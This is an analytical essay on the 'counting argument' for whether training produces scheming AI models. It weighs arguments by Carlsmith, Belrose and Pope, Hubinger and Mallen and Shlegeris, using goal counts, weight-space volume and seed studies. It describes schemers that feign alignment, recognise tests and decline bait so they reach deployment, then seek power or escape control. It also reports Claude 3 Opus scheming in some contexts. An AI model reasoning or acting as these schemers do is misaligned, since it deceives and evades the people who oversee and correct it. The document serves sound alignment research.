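Networks that behave alike in training can work differently inside, but this alone doesn't support the counting argument for schemers. The argument relies on there being a very large number of possible goals. Several mechanisms can serve the same goal, so counting each one as a separate goal can overstate the total. The number of mechanisms also doesn't determine how often training produces any of them.

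### The counting argument in full

Carlsmith compares the kinds of model that would do well in training. Suppose that developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is the period over which training gives the model an incentive to plan. Four kinds of model would earn high reward:

- A "training saint" wants the gold coins themselves.
- A reward-seeker wants the reward for the episode, and collects coins to get it.
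- A model with a misgeneralized goal wants something that nearly always comes with the coins.
- A schemer wants something beyond the episode, and collects coins because performing well will help it gain power later.

The argument then has four steps.

1. Every kind of model except the schemer needs a fairly specific goal, closely tied to the coins or the reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. It may want as many paperclips as possible over all time, or staples, or happiness, provided that scheming is a good way to get them.
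3. So more of the possible models that do well in training are schemers.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts the move from step 3 to step 4. That move works if training is equally likely to produce each possible model, but schemers differ from the other kinds of model in ways that may affect which kind training produces. Similarly, if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is weak evidence about where Bob had dinner, because Bob may prefer Mexican food.

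Large numbers of goals may also matter less than they seem to. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, a ratio Carlsmith made up. If each training step can at least halve the set of candidate goals, 100 steps of selection are enough to cancel the schemers' advantage, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps.

Carlsmith calls this version the "strict" counting argument and gives more weight to a "hazy" one. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good reason to think training avoids it. A model might also perform well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith wouldn't take that as seriously, since so few goals lead to it. The number of goals therefore makes scheming worth considering but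 doesn't determine its probability. Carlsmith admits that this reasoning is informal and unprincipled.

### The same reasoning predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary networks. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Far more functions overfit than generalize, because a function that overfits can give any answers to new inputs. If the number of functions of each kind determined the outcome, training would almost always produce a network that overfits.

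Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit all the training problems is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561

By a rough calculation, only one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets more than half of the other problems right, yet trained networks generalize to new problems.

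Ordinary training finds networks that generalize well even though networks can also represent functions that fit the training data and fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples. These "poisoned" networks fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though many of the bad solutions were close by in the space of possible weights.

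Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. A die has six faces, but it can also point in a continuous range of directions. If we treated all the directions as equally likely, we would expect dice to come to rest on an edge or a corner.

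One could defend the counting argument by applying indifference only to whatever explains everything else. If a model had a "goal slot" whose contents determined its behavior, we could be indifferent between the possible contents without being indifferent between behaviors. Belrose and Pope reply that networks probably don't have such a slot, and that talk of goals is mostly a way of summarizing behavior.

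Belrose and Pope add that even an explicit internal objective may not be what a system pursues. In their example, a language model proposes many plans for a hospital operation, and a classifier picks the one that seems least likely to lead to a lawsuit. As the number of proposals grows, the system will find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, rather than start plotting to prevent lawsuits. One such plan has the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They put the probability that scheming emerges on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less.

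Carlsmith replies by extending the story about Bob. The city also has a thousand movie theaters and a hundred golf courses, and Bob went golfing. Anyone who bet on a movie was wrong, but has learned little about where Bob eats. Likewise, the absence of overfitting is evidence against schemers only if whatever prevents overfitting also prevents schemers. A preference for simple solutions would explain why networks don't overfit, but it might favor schemers, who can have very simple goals.

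Carlsmith is right that the failure of one counting argument doesn't make schemers unlikely. But this reply doesn't make the strict argument sound. Predicting what training will produce from the number of schemer goals still requires showing that training is about equally likely to reach each of them.

### What is there to count?

The dispute is partly about what to count. There are at least four options, which the room with the cheese can illustrate.

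| What we count | Example | Two networks count as one if they have |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter settings | One complete list of weights | Exactly the same weights |
| Mechanisms | Planning a route, or looking up a stored move | The same internal computation |
| Input-output functions | The moves a network makes in every possible room | The same output for every input |
| Goals | Reaching the cheese | The same outcome that they seek |

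Many parameter settings can compute the same function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) gives a simple example in which multiplying the weights in one layer by a number and dividing those in the next layer by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. Several functions can also serve one goal. For example, two networks may both reach the cheese, one by going up then right and the other by going right then up.

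Suppose that p(w) is the probability that training ends at the weights w. The probability of a function f is then the sum over all the weights that compute it:

P(f) = Σ p(w), for every w that computes f

A function with more implementations has more terms in this sum, so it tends to be more probable. But the extra implementations don't add goals. A million settings that send a network to the corner may make corner-seeking likely, but they all implement the same goal.

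AI researcher Alex Turner thinks the usual counting argument is wrong to count functions. Turner says a better argument would estimate how much of the space of possible weights leads to scheming, including all the ways to implement each function. Nobody knows how to do that yet, so Turner thinks the existing arguments provide almost no evidence that pretraining followed by light training on human feedback will produce a schemer. Turner does not rule out scheming or address systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously.

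### Counting programs

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied to Belrose and Pope that the count was never meant to be over functions. He imagines a computer that reads its program from an endless string of random bits. If a program is determined by the first k bits, its probability is 2⁻ᵏ, because the remaining bits can be anything.

Suppose the training data are points on a straight line. A program that draws the line is short and leaves the rest of the string free to vary, so a large share of all strings contain it. A program that memorizes every point is longer, so a smaller share of strings contain it. Counted this way, most of the strings that fit the data generalize correctly, and the overfitting problem disappears.

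Hubinger then applies the same method to goals. Let a be the number of bits needed to specify an aligned objective, l the number needed to specify that the objective is long-term, and b the number needed to fill in a particular long-term objective. To take invented numbers, suppose that a = 20, l = 15 and b = 10. Any particular deceptive objective takes 25 bits, which makes it 1/32 as probable as the aligned one. But there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to fill in the last ten bits, so the total probability of the deceptive objectives is

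1,024 × 2⁻²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵ = 32 × 2⁻²⁰

Together, they are 32 times as probable as the aligned objective. The number of goals can legitimately matter in this way, because the comparison takes account of how improbable each one is.

The conclusion depends on l being smaller than a. If the aligned objective took only 12 bits, it would be eight times as probable as all the deceptive objectives combined. Hubinger also assumes that a model divides neatly into knowledge of the world, a search procedure and an objective, but acknowledges that this is unrealistic.

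Belrose responded that the method isn't indifferent, because it gives short programs exponentially more weight, and that there is little reason to expect neural networks to resemble random programs. Hubinger accepts that real training doesn't favor simplicity alone, but considers the model a reasonable first approximation because networks generally don't overfit. So the two sides mainly disagree about which solutions training favors when several fit the data, and more evidence that several solutions exist would not settle that.

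### Does the space of weights predict what training finds?

Perhaps we could measure how much of weight space leads to each outcome. According to the "volume hypothesis", networks generalize well because, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize take up far more of the space than those that don't. If so, weights chosen at random from those that fit should generalize about as well as weights found by ordinary training.

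Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested this on small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Even their smallest network had 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings, too many to check, so they used a random walk through the settings to estimate how many fit all the training examples and reached each level of accuracy on new ones. A setting chosen at random from those that fit the training examples would almost certainly have the most common level of accuracy. These are the results for that network on handwritten digits.

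| Training examples | Random choice among weights that fit | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

A random choice among the *functions* that fit would get about 10% of new examples right, since there are ten digits to choose from. A random choice among the weights that fit does much better, because some functions have more implementations than others. Gradient descent, the usual training method, does better still, so it must favor some of the weights that fit over others. This gap narrowed with more data in most of the cases that Pakman and colleagues tested. However, their networks and training sets were tiny, and the networks' weights could take only two values, unlike those of ordinary networks.

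*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the hypothesis fails in a simplified model when the network is wide compared with its depth.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured the region of weights around a trained network in which its behavior stays nearly the same. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated that randomly chosen starting weights would fall in that region about once in 10^360,000,000 tries. They also found that the region was smaller for a poisoned image classifier than for a normal one, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But the method covers only points reachable in a straight line from a single network without much change in behavior. Other regions may produce the same behavior, so the method doesn't give the total volume for a function, let alone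 for a goal.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest that future work instead measure the share of starting weights from which training arrives at a given behavior. This share is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behavior. Training a network with many seeds estimates this share by sampling, at least for behavior that a test can reveal.

### Four mechanisms and a hundred runs

Suppose that researchers train 100 copies of a network in the cheese room, changing only the seed. All the copies reach the cheese in training, where it is always in the corner. The researchers then move the cheese, examine each copy's internal activity and find four mechanisms. (All the numbers are invented.)

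| Mechanism | Where it leads | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plans a route to the cheese before moving | Cheese | 9 |
| Makes whichever move brings it closer to the cheese | Cheese | 7 |
| Looks up a stored move for each arrangement of the room | Cheese | 4 |
| Makes whichever move brings it closer to the corner | Corner | 80 |

Three of the four mechanisms lead to the cheese, so someone who treated the mechanisms as equally likely would give the next copy a 75% chance of seeking the cheese. Someone who treated the two goals as equally likely would say 50%. Only an estimate based on the runs reflects what training does. Of the 100 runs, 80 produced corner-seekers, so the estimated chance that the next copy seeks the cheese is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 29%.

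The number of mechanisms also depends on how finely the researchers divide them. If they noticed that the corner-seekers measured distance in five slightly different ways and counted each one separately, they would have eight mechanisms instead of four. The share leading to the cheese would fall from 75% to 37.5%, even though none of the networks had changed. The table doesn't settle the number of goals either, because under some definitions the copy with stored moves doesn't have one.

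Real training can favor one outcome just as strongly. The CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level whatever their seed, and the one-layer networks trained on parentheses all learned to count when weight decay was used.

A mechanism that never appears in 100 runs could still have a probability of up to about 3%, which would matter a great deal if the mechanism were dangerous. Run frequencies also apply only to the procedure that produced them, and a small change to the training levels can shift them substantially, as it did in CoinRun.

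### What different kinds of disagreement show

If two copies use different mechanisms but give the same output for every possible input, the difference is redundancy and is no evidence that their goals differ. Belrose and Pope point out that a change in goals that didn't affect behavior in any situation would have no practical consequences. The difference in mechanism could still matter later, because further training might change the two copies in different ways. Researchers can't test every input, so they can only know that copies agree on the inputs tested so far. They have found different machinery behind similar behavior. For example, copies that followed the nesting rule contained attention heads with opposite effects on it.

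When both the mechanisms and the behavior on new data differ, we have good evidence of underspecification. Most of the disagreement in seed studies is of this kind. It supports the claim that training can leave some of a network's behavior undetermined, but not that schemers can have a wide range of goals. The maze agents that relied on different color channels made different choices, but none of them had goals beyond the maze or knew that it was in training, so more agents like them would not add any long-term goals to the count.

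A bad outcome is also possible without underspecification. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that training may produce a misaligned system even if the data single out aligned behavior as the best solution, because a simpler solution may do almost as well. The maze agents are a small example, since they kept going to the corner even though the cheese was elsewhere in a few training levels. When this happens, all the seeds might learn the same wrong goal.

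Finally, copies may agree in every test and still have different goals. If the counting argument is right, we should expect this of schemers that can recognize tests. Seed studies that compare only behavior can't detect such differences. The agreement isn't evidence of scheming either, because copies that all had the intended goal would also agree. *from personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* raises a similar concern about training that improves a model's results on alignment tests without changing its underlying motives, and calls for methods that can distinguish between competing accounts of those motives.

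Carlsmith discusses an objection from the researcher Katja Grace. Once a model is scheming, the content of its goal no longer affects how it behaves in training, so nothing in training keeps the goal fixed, and it might drift from, say, paperclips to staples. Such drift would help produce the variety of goals that the counting argument assumes. But it would also weaken the motive for scheming, because a model has less reason to protect a goal that is likely to change anyway.

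### What else a schemer needs

Even if researchers showed that different seeds produce different goals, they would need three more premises to conclude that some of the resulting models are schemers.

The model has to understand that it is in training and know what training rewards. Carlsmith calls this situational awareness and expects advanced models that work on real-world tasks to have it, because it helps with those tasks and the necessary information is easy to get. The networks in most seed studies have nothing like it.

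The model also needs a goal that extends beyond the episode. Goals may have no time limit by default, so a model that learned to want coins might want them forever. But training penalizes a long-term goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward now for something later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, treats the emergence of undesirable long-term goals as the most uncertain part of the case for deceptive alignment, and rates it anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

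Finally, the model needs a reason to think that complying with training will serve its goal. Good performance has to protect the goal from change, and models with that goal have to gain enough power later to make the effort worthwhile. Carlsmith doubts that either condition would reliably hold. Training may change the goal even if the model performs well. If someone stacked bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine continually adjusted their brain to make them stack better, they might end up caring about bricks instead of the charity. The model may also be too weak to escape human control, in which case its plan would depend on a later, stronger model sharing its goal.

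Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a model will scheme if it is goal-directed, situationally aware, and trained on varied, long tasks. This estimate leaves out the uncertainty about whether training produces such models. Seed studies of classifiers and maze agents offer almost no evidence about any of these three conditions.

### Weighing motives by how training selects them

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer an alternative to a bare count. They start from the idea that a motive gains influence over a model when it leads to behavior that training reinforces. In the simplest version of their account, training selects equally strongly for three kinds of motive:

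- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something closely connected with it, such as influence over how the deployed model behaves.
- Schemers want something that deployment would help them get, such as long-term power.
- "Kludges" are collections of narrower motives and habits that together earn high reward. A model might want to pass the tests in programming tasks and to please the user in conversation.

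Since all three lead to the same behavior in training, the outcome depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning everything else that makes training favor some motives over others. Suppose that a kind of motive comes in N versions, with an average prior weight q, and that training selects for it with strength s. One way to write the idea is

P(kind) ∝ N × q × s

A counting argument supplies only N. If there were 1,000 scheming motives for every fitness-seeking one, but each had 1/500 of the prior weight of a fitness-seeking motive and training selected for it a quarter as strongly, schemers would be half as likely as fitness-seekers (1,000 × 1/500 × 1/4 = 0.5). These numbers are invented too, and nobody knows the real ones. If researchers could identify the motives of models from many training runs, they could estimate the whole product from the frequencies without working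 out its parts.

Mallen and Shlegeris accept that the number of possible goals favors schemers over fitness-seekers, but they list several considerations against schemers. A schemer has to work out how good performance will serve its long-term goal, and training may favor models that skip this reasoning. A schemer that only earns reward in training might also turn into a reward-seeker, because the rest of its motivation goes unused. And models may stay close to their habits from pretraining, as current language models largely do.

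The strength of selection changes once developers test their models and retrain the ones that fail. For example, developers can offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts and reveals itself, while a competent schemer declines because it wants to reach deployment. Repeated testing could then remove the reward-seekers and leave the schemers. But a schemer that is bad at recognizing tests may mistake one for a real chance to seize power, and then testing removes it too. The same tests can therefore make schemers more or less likely, depending on how capable the schemers are.

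There is already some evidence that a model can combine the ingredients of scheming. Mallen and Shlegeris report that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, rarely schemed overall, but did so for animal welfare in some contexts and for long-run harmlessness in others. We can't tell from a single model how often models trained with other seeds would have done the same.

A follow-up from May 2026, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that motives with identical effects in training can have very different effects in deployment. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how AI systems may change their motives by reflecting on them or by passing ideas to one another, which could matter more than the original training.

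Mallen and Shlegeris also warn that their account will be of little use if the result of training depends heavily on the order of events. A model that tries a way of cheating early on and gets caught may never try it again, even though a subtler version would have earned more reward. Another seed might find the subtler version first. Seed studies could show how often such accidents change a model's final behavior by comparing the full training histories of many copies.
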